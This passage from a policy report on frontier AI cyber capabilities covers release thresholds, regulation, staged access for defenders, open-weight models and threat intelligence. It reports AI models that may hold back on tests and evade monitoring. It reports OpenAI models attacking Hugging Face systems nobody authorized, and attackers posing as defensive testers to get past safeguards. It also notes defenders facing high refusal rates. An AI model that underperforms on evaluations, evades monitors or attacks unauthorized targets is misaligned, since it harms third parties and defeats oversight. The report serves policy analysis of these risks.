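- **A weaker test.** If testers catch only 60 percent of dangerous models, because their budget is too small or some models hold back, the probability of danger after a negative result is 11 percent. That is above the 10 percent line, so passing the test no longer justifies release.
- **A higher starting probability.** If half of new models are dangerous, as might be true of the successors to a model already rated Critical, a negative result on the original test also leaves 11 percent.
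- **A mistake that can't be undone.** If a missed dangerous model costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, perhaps because its developer would publish its parameters, restriction pays above 2 percent. A 3 percent risk is then too high.
- **A costlier false alarm.** If defenders badly need the model and the two mistakes cost the same, restriction pays only above 50 percent, and a positive result barely justifies it.

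Nobody knows the real values to use in this calculation. Testers can estimate how often a test wrongly flags weak models, but only a handful of models have been rated dangerous, too few to estimate how often the test misses one. The calculation still helps, because it makes people who disagree about a release say whether they disagree about the test, the starting probability or the consequences of a wrong decision.

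### What limits a regulator

Government testers usually depend on the developer for access. When AISI examined Astra, it used summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80 percent of these were missing in long simulated attacks. AISI warned that such gaps could undermine the monitoring it planned to do during cyber tests. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) argued that voluntary information sharing would probably become inadequate as transparency became more costly for companies, and recommended that the US government prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case that happened.

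Evaluators also have little time. AISI had limited time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring, and it did not complete the part that involved long tasks. Two months later, it did its twelve Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. It must have run several at once, which left little opportunity to learn from one run and improve the next.

Few people can do this work. Egan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies employ most of the technical experts, but companies lack national security expertise. A regulator needs people with both, and some of them need security clearances to compare a model's abilities with secret information about attackers. OpenAI's browser test ran for a total of 41 hours under expert supervision. If a regulator tested 20 such targets to check a claim about "many" systems, it might need more than 800 hours of supervised runs, with specialists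 in each product.

A model can change after the regulator has assessed it. OpenAI added always-on agents powered by Astra less than four weeks after releasing the model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Retesting after every update would be impossible, but if the regulator tested only once, the result would apply to a product that people no longer use. A rule therefore has to specify which changes, including new harnesses, require a new test.

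Governments need fewer staff if they rely on private evaluators, but a company that hires its own evaluator can choose a different one next time. Four private organizations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI values long relationships with such testers because they learn its policies and systems. That knowledge is useful, but a long relationship also gives testers a reason to avoid upsetting a regular client. If this pressure lowered the share of dangerous models they caught from 90 to 60 percent, a clean report would no longer support release in the invented case. A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the developer a fee.

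### Powers in the EU and the United States

The EU already has legal powers over the most capable models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025, and the EU AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to Riegler and colleagues, the Office can demand information, request access to a model to run its own evaluation and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. The Act also allows fines.

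These powers address the problem of access but not the shortage of time and specialists. They also don't set the level at which a model becomes too capable. The Act presumes systemic risk based on the amount of computation used in training and contains no cyber threshold as specific as OpenAI's, so the AI Office may have to rely on the developers' own definitions. That would fit the emerging consensus, described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that companies should publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

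Apart from export controls, US oversight still relies on voluntary commitments, including testing against the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which added commitments on auditing. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

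Congress was considering three major proposals in early December, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive feature |
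|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | The AI Office can evaluate models and restrict their availability |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies hire their own outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Least prescriptive of the three US proposals, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Newly proposed in the Senate | An advanced model needs approval before release |
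| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some unintended actions of their models |

The proposals differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release an advanced model until the government approved it, so an inconclusive test would favor delay. A power to block models implies that the regulator has to act to stop a release, so an inconclusive test would favor release unless the law specified otherwise. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

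The original FRONTIER Act relied on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, head of the organization Fathom, supported that approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law, so a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better than fixed rules. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose the verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient ones.

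The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues the opposite in its comments on an earlier blueprint for regulation. It says that with only about five leading laboratories to oversee, government testers might be faster and more independent than an auditing industry built from nothing. But a requirement to pass government tests depends on CAISI's capacity to run them. If CAISI can properly examine four models a year and developers release twelve, officials will have to delay the other eight, allow their release without a proper examination, or accept someone else's tests.

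## Dual-use research: weighing defensive benefit against misuse

A capability threshold determines when a developer has to act, but not what to do with a model or finding that both defenders and attackers want. Most research on AI and hacking is dual-use, meaning that people can use its results to protect or to harm.

### Three separate decisions

Suppose a university team wants to build a system that searches hospital software for flaws. Someone has to decide whether the team should build it, what the team should publish and who should get the tool. These are separate decisions, though public arguments often treat them as one. For example, the team could build the system, report each flaw privately to the vendor, publish only the number of flaws and share the tool with a few software makers.

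Doing the research, publishing it and releasing the tool also carry different risks. Doing the research creates knowledge that a spy could steal. Publishing it gives that knowledge to everyone, although many readers couldn't use it. Releasing the tool lets people do damage without that knowledge.

Anthropic made these choices separately for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It tested the model's attack skills at length. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results but omits most of the details, because more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about some of the vulnerabilities, and promised to replace each hash with the full document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers.

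### The questions that decide a case

- **Can anyone fix the flaw, and how soon?** If the imaging vendor can release a fix in two weeks, a short silence costs little. If no fix is possible, silence just keeps hospitals from learning that they should take the server offline.
- **Who else will find it, and when?** Secrecy is worth most when nobody else is close. If a rival is a month behind, it buys a month.
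- **How much skill does misuse take?** Few people can turn a vague description of a flaw into an attack, but a model can do that work for them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.
- **Whom does a restriction shut out?** Some of the people it keeps away would have used the tool for defense, and they may have no good alternative.
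- **Can the decision be reversed?** A developer that restricts a model can open it up later. If it sells access through its own servers, it can still tighten filters or close accounts. Once it publishes the parameters, as Zhang explains, users can copy, modify and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight.

Whether to disclose a flaw depends on both how long it will take to fix and how soon others will find it. A flaw that takes two years to fix calls for secrecy if others are ten years from finding it, but for an immediate public warning if they are six months away.

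### The case for staged access

Staged access makes sense only if the new model gives attackers something they don't already have. There was strong evidence that Mythos Preview would do so by writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

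The argument also assumes that the developer can't remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack. They say the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If that is right, a model that excels at repair will usually be good at attack too, so the developer has to control who uses it.

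The case for giving defenders early access also depends on when attackers are likely to get a similar model. There is less reason to hurry if they are unlikely ever to get one, and defenders have no time to use the model if attackers are about to get one. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short. In May, a month after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a person familiar with the model called roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). But OpenAI restricted its model too, so the public still had access to neither.

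Defenders who get early access must then protect people who don't. They can do this by fixing shared software, because a fix in Firefox protects every user who installs it. Riley reported that an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla has fixed many of them. This works less well for volunteer projects, whose maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

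Finally, the developer has to keep attackers out of the program. Access programs check the user as well as the request, because attackers can disguise their requests as defensive work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations by presenting the work as defensive testing.

### How OpenAI vets defenders

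OpenAI's access program for defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The last row gives the share of requests the model completed in an internal test of advanced tasks, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
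| Intended users | Everyone | Most approved defenders | Teams authorized to test attacks |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained for security work |
| Advanced requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

To get access, applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes it harder for someone else to take over their account.

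OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Cyber. In November it released the model first to a select group of approved customers within Daybreak Red. By default, these customers' automated requests must come from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restricted access to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

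Even with an honest user, a model can do harm by attacking things the user never authorized, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI built a test around that incident that gives the model a hard task and surrounds it with easy targets the model must leave alone. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these targets in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no such attacks. This is a large improvement, but on a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

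Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and in October Anthropic reorganized its own program into three tiers. The leading US developers now broadly agree on giving access in stages and differ mainly over how many people to include.

### What critics say

A rural hospital may have nobody to apply for access to a powerful model or to run it. OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders. Its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits, and its *Daybreak securing the world* describes a program that puts OpenAI's models into security companies' products. The hospital also benefits if its software vendors have access. But the small company behind a little-used imaging program may be no more able to apply than the hospital, in which case criminals could be the first to search that program for vulnerabilities with a powerful model.

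Foreign defenders also face the risk that the developer's government will cut off their access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that after the US export directive of June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning or contractual remedy. They consider this a future danger rather than an immediate one, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Their proposals include negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models as a fallback. That fallback conflicts with staged access, because an open-weight model that a foreign hospital can use for defense is also available to everyone else.

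Staged access also gives developers power over who is well defended. When OpenAI launched an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, it said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," Johnson reported. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it also argued against restricting advanced abilities to a very small group of partners. Yet OpenAI still has to approve each applicant, and GPT-6 Cyber also began with a small group. The US government has influenced access too, including which organizations got Mythos 5 in June.

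The programs also concentrate information. OpenAI required top-tier users of GPT-5.4-Cyber to let it retain their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* points out that OpenAI can then see which systems researchers are probing, and that anyone who stole its logs would have a guide to unpatched flaws. But OpenAI needs those logs to catch a vetted user who turns out to be an attacker. Keeping the logs for less time and restricting who can read them would reduce the danger while still allowing monitoring.

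Developers usually supply much of the evidence that their own models are dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings also serve as publicity for companies that need enormous sums to train models. A company losing customers to a rival, however, has a reason to call its model safe. Outside testers don't always agree with the developer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multistep tasks, according to Riley. For Mythos Preview, AISI's ranges and ExploitBench supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance. Developers' self-interest is therefore a good reason to require outside tests, but it gives little reason to think that the restriction on Mythos Preview was unfounded.

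Safeguards also hinder legitimate security work. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work. In its test, removing the filters barely changed the completion rate for the most advanced requests, because the model itself still refused them. But attackers make such requests too, so the safeguards are partly meant to keep that rate low. The test didn't measure how often a model refuses routine work, such as checking whether a fix is correct, which would better indicate how much safeguards hinder defenders.

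### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments had already learned that a rule against hacking tools can easily restrict defenders too. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control technology related to "intrusion software." They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

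The definition of intrusion software described what the software did, such as evading protections in order to extract data or change how a program runs. An exploit that a researcher writes to prove a flaw is real can do the same. The controls applied to systems for creating or operating intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, not to the intrusion software itself. This did little to reassure researchers, because explaining an exploit to a foreign vendor could count as exporting the technology to develop one.

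In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls, and security companies and researchers objected strongly. They feared they would need licenses to share information about flaws with foreign colleagues, or to send penetration-testing tools to their own offices abroad. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The contest paid researchers for finding flaws that the phones' makers could then fix.

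The United States dropped the proposal and asked for changes. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The US rule, with its own exceptions for security work, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The evidence of harm to defensive research consists mostly of objections and individual cases like HP's, so the number of flaws that went unreported is unknown. Even so, the episode strongly supports writing the exemptions before a control takes effect. Vetting users avoids part of the problem, because an exploit that is acceptable from a hospital's security contractor can be unacceptable from a stranger. The June 2026 directive instead set its restrictions by nationality, so they applied to foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers.

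### Kimi K3 and the life of a restriction

A restriction loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the meantime. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities in June. The US models' average ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

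| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run the model's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench by completing the easier steps, but never got as far as running its own code. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The testers had disabled the US models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' capabilities and not how they would normally behave.

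These results are uncertain because the samples are small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Zero in 41 is compatible with a rate of up to about 9 percent on similar flaws. The testers called the assessment preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The results suggest that restricting a model keeps some abilities out of wide use for longer than others. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on April 7. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released just over three months later, also completed the range, though less reliably. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed it too. The restriction on Mythos Preview had therefore lost much of its value for preventing attacks on small, weakly defended networks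 by July. But Mythos Preview had run its own code on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 managed none, so the restriction still kept the important ability to write the hardest exploits from people who relied on open-weight models.

Moonshot did later release the parameters, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on tests of single skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, the gap was seven months. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an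 unusually large advance. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its tests may slightly understate what they can do.

Attacks may also become much cheaper as open-weight models catch up. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

Defenders can't use all of this gap, because it starts when the closed model is released, which may be before they have access to it. If the gap is four months and a hospital's software vendor spends two of them applying for access, the vendor has two months left to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

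### Calculating the value of a restriction

Suppose restricting access to a model prevents 5 units of harm from misuse each month but loses 3 units of defensive benefit, because some defenders can't use the model. After four months, an equally capable open-weight model appears. From then on, the restriction prevents no harm, but the defenders without access still lose 3 units of benefit a month.

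| Length of restriction | Misuse averted | Defensive benefit forgone | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 4 months | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| 10 months | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The best time to lift this restriction is when the open-weight model appears. Its net effect falls to zero after about 6.7 months, when the forgone benefit reaches 20 units, and each further month adds to a net loss.

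The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If the open-weight model appears after two months instead of four, a four-month restriction averts only 10 units and loses 2 overall.
- If a broader access program cuts the forgone benefit from 3 units to 1, four months of restriction gain 16 units and even ten months gain 10. Letting in more good defenders can therefore matter more than choosing the right end date.
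- If attackers get around the restriction half the time, it averts only 2.5 units a month and does more harm than good from the start.
- If half the excluded benefit returns because defenders switch to the open-weight model, the loss after the fourth month is 1.5 units a month. Ten months of restriction then lose only 1 unit overall. Some hospitals will not be able to switch.

The calculation also leaves out the lasting value of a head start. A flaw that a software maker fixes in the second month stays fixed after the restriction ends. If such fixes prevented another 10 units of harm, the ten-month restriction would break even.

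Nobody has measured how much misuse a restriction prevents each month, how much defensive benefit it blocks, or how much of the benefit from early fixes would have come anyway. There is also no agreed way to compare the harm of a canceled surgery with that of a stolen database. AISI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind, but only after the models came out. Since a developer can't know in advance when an equally capable open-weight model will appear, it makes more sense to review a restriction after each major open-weight release than to fix its end date at the start.

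### Cryptography, where a fix can take years

A vendor can often repair the hospital's imaging program in days or weeks. Replacing the cryptography that protects its patient records means changing many programs and devices, some of which may have no update available. Attackers can also copy encrypted records now and decrypt them later if someone finds a way, and new encryption won't protect the copies they already have.

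On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

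The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement mentions no such request and announces no pause.

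People disagree about whether to continue the research, but much less about publication and access. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A replacement for the weak cryptography exists, but even Anthropic and OpenAI, with their resources, had expected to take several years to switch. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Hospitals will probably take longer. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. Misuse still appears difficult. VandeHei reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If someone later turned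 the mathematics into a practical program, far less skilled people could use it.

Keeping the method secret prevents independent cryptographers from checking the findings or helping decide which systems most urgently need attention. But the method can still be published later, and publication can't be undone.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on December 4 for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She believes nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement and add that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

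This argument is strong against the claim that a pause would keep the weaknesses secret indefinitely. It is weaker against the fear of theft, because a spy could give China a result years before its own researchers found it. Which danger is greater depends on how far behind those researchers are.

Suppose hospitals would need four years to replace their encryption, but only two if the research led to a warning. If a hostile state would find a practical attack on its own in three years, hospitals would be exposed for one year without the research and not at all with it. But if the state stole the attack from a laboratory after six months, they would be exposed for a year and a half. The research would reduce average exposure as long as the chance of theft was below two in three. If the state needed five years to find the attack on its own, hospitals would finish in time without the research,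 and any chance of theft would make them worse off.

The public warning has strengthened the case for a pause. Hospitals can now replace the old cryptography faster whether or not the laboratories continue, so further research on it has to offer some other benefit, such as showing which systems to replace first.

The case for a pause doesn't extend to the new standards. Banks, hospitals and governments are about to depend on them, and it is much better to find any serious weakness before everyone has switched. A narrower pause could stop laboratories from developing the known weaknesses into practical attacks while letting them keep testing the new standards. That line would be hard to enforce inside a laboratory, since the same models and researchers may do both kinds of work.

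## Threat intelligence: how secret evidence about attacks reaches policymakers

Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks computer systems, how, and with what tools. Policymakers need it because their decisions about access and warnings depend on what attackers are already doing, and also on what tests show a model can do. Companies, victims and governments each hold part of this evidence, and governments keep some of it secret.

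### What each source shows

When the gang attacks the hospital, the company whose model it uses may have a record of the gang's requests. The hospital has its server logs, and an intelligence agency may be reading the gang's messages, but nobody has all three. The table below draws partly on *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay that compares these sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
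|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage logs | What a user asked a model to do, step by step | Other companies' models, models on attackers' own machines, and often what happened to the victim |
| Security firms | Malicious programs, traces on customers' machines, criminals' markets and forums | Organizations that aren't customers, and skilled attackers who keep off the forums |
| Victims' reports | That a breach happened, and roughly how many people it affected | Breaches that nobody noticed or reported, and usually the attacker's tools |
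| Police | Seized devices, payments, suspects' statements | Most cybercrime, because few victims report it |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign attackers' plans, messages and equipment | Groups they aren't watching |

AI companies' usage logs give the most detail on how attackers use AI. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how hard the company looked as well as how many users broke the rules. Attackers can also spread their work across several companies' services. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in one campaign in February 2026, so each company may have seen only part of it.

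When victims report a larger share of cybercrime, it can look as if crime has increased. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15 percent of cybercrime to law enforcement. If that share rose to 30 percent, police would record twice as many cases without any increase in crime.

Companies also decide what to publish, and security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge. The essay proposes a public-interest exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool what they see. This would help investigators piece together a campaign split across several services, but it wouldn't help with a campaign that left no trace on any of them.

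### When attackers run their own models

When a gang runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the developer receives no usage logs to examine and has no account to close.

Suppose attackers carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks a month through commercial services, and the companies running those services notice half of them. If the attackers move 80 of those attacks to their own machines, the companies notice 10 of the remaining 20. Recorded misuse falls from 50 cases a month to 10, although attackers are just as active. It stays at 10 even if the hidden attacks then double to 160.

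The essay predicts that attackers will leave commercial services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too strict, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. It predicts that officials will lose sight of the most sophisticated attackers in particular. Attackers would then look less skilled in the remaining logged cases than they are.

This move appears to have begun. The FBI's November notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes a free program that directs AI models through the stages of an attack. Its developer released it in July and said it was for authorized security testing. Attackers' copies most commonly used low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

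Some attackers may rent such a model from a hosting company instead of running it on their own computers. The company would have logs, but perhaps in a country that won't share them. Others buy resold access to commercial models, in which case the developer's logs record the reseller's account rather than the actual user.

Without logs, investigators have to infer the use of AI from what an intruder leaves behind, such as signs of actions too fast for a person. Attackers can hide this by slowing down. Sometimes investigators find direct evidence by luck. In one case the essay mentions, a security firm got into an attacker's server and found the instructions the attacker had written for an AI coding agent. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. Many people had therefore installed the program, but some of those copies may belong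 to lawful testers, and the count leaves out any behind a firewall.

### The public evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public case is still the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the group broke into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing 1 to 4 hours of the model's work.

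This is good evidence that a capable group could have a model do most of the work of an attack. It doesn't show how many of the break-ins depended on the model, because nobody knows how the group would have done without it. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models. It named no victims and published too little for outsiders to confirm who was responsible. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, according to independent analysts, the group's tools were mostly ordinary and free, and that the coordination and volume were new.

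A year later, government agencies described much more widespread attacks. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency blamed freely available attack programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there had been. It said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

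Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's message had sounded different. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords, rather than newly discovered flaws.

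In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns worldwide "since at least October." The FBI cited reports it had received and its own investigations, but identified neither the targeted agencies nor the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). An FBI notice in November had said the ARTEX campaigns were under way by August, so these warnings don't reliably show when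 AI-enabled attacks began to rise.

The agencies also differ on what attackers gain. CISA says the programs increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. The FBI's November notice adds that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on many targets at once. On either account, officials should expect more attacks from the groups they already know, and if the FBI is right, they should also expect new attackers. The FBI's notice gives no figures on attackers' skill that would show which account is correct.

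The warnings that these three agencies issued within two weeks are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the agencies share information and name some of the same programs. Some of the warnings may also be based on the same incidents.

Japan has published actual numbers. The table uses the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of breach reports that involve unauthorized access.

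| Reports received, 2026 | Number | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports rose about fivefold from September to October. The first half of October brought about two-thirds as many reports as the entire previous fiscal year, which had 1,256 according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures leave out most financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number is probably higher.

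*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese data, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. The commission's table can't confirm this, because it has no category for AI.

### Why a count of incidents does not isolate AI

One break-in can produce many reports, because in Japan a contractor and its clients may each report it. If a gang breaks into a payroll company with 200 clients, the commission could receive up to 201 reports. This may explain part of the October jump, since *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a rise in this kind of breach. The commission also counts reports by the month they arrive, so some of the October reports may concern attacks from September.

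Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many attacks happened because of AI. Suppose a country has 100 attacks in August, 10 of them with AI, and 150 in October, 90 of them with AI. AI-assisted attacks have risen ninefold, but the total has risen by only half, because many gangs have switched tools. AI added 50 attacks if October would have had 100 without it, but none if a leaked list of passwords would have pushed the total to 150 anyway.

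Detection can distort the count of AI-assisted attacks in either direction. The NCSC says current attack programs are easy to spot, so AI-assisted attacks may be overrepresented among detected attacks. After a public warning, investigators also look harder for AI and find more of it. If the programs become stealthier, the count could fall even as the number of attacks rises.

A steady incident count can also hide a change in who is attacking. In spring 2026, the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same as the previous fall. But it now traced most of them to foreign governments rather than criminals, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

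ARTEX's developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation, so the withdrawal changed little about what attackers could use. If it had cut off their access, it might have provided a natural experiment, in which a drop in attacks soon afterward would have been evidence that the program was causing them.

Officials would learn more from a random sample of breaches. For each breach, investigators could establish which stages AI carried out, how long those stages took, and whether the same group had managed similar attacks before. The sample would have to include breaches with no sign of AI so that investigators could compare them with the others.

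### From an intercepted message to a public warning

Intelligence agencies can sometimes fill these gaps, but their evidence changes before it reaches the people who use it. Suppose an agency is reading the messages of the gang that attacked the hospital.

1. **Collection.** A gang member writes that a model produced the exploit for the imaging program overnight and that more hospitals are next. The agency has this gang's messages but not those of other gangs, so it can't tell whether the case is typical.
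2. **Analysis.** Analysts compare the message with traces on the hospital's server and consider whether the member is boasting. Most of the explanations they reject never reach the finished report.
3. **Likelihood and confidence.** The analysts put the chance of another hospital attack within a month at 70 percent. They write that an attack is "likely" and, separately, that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. Readers no longer see the 70.
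4. **Removal of sources and methods.** Quoting the message would tell the gang that someone is reading its chats. The agency removes the quotation and the date. It also removes the name of the model, because only the message revealed it. Readers can no longer check the finding, and officials who regulate models have lost the detail they most needed.
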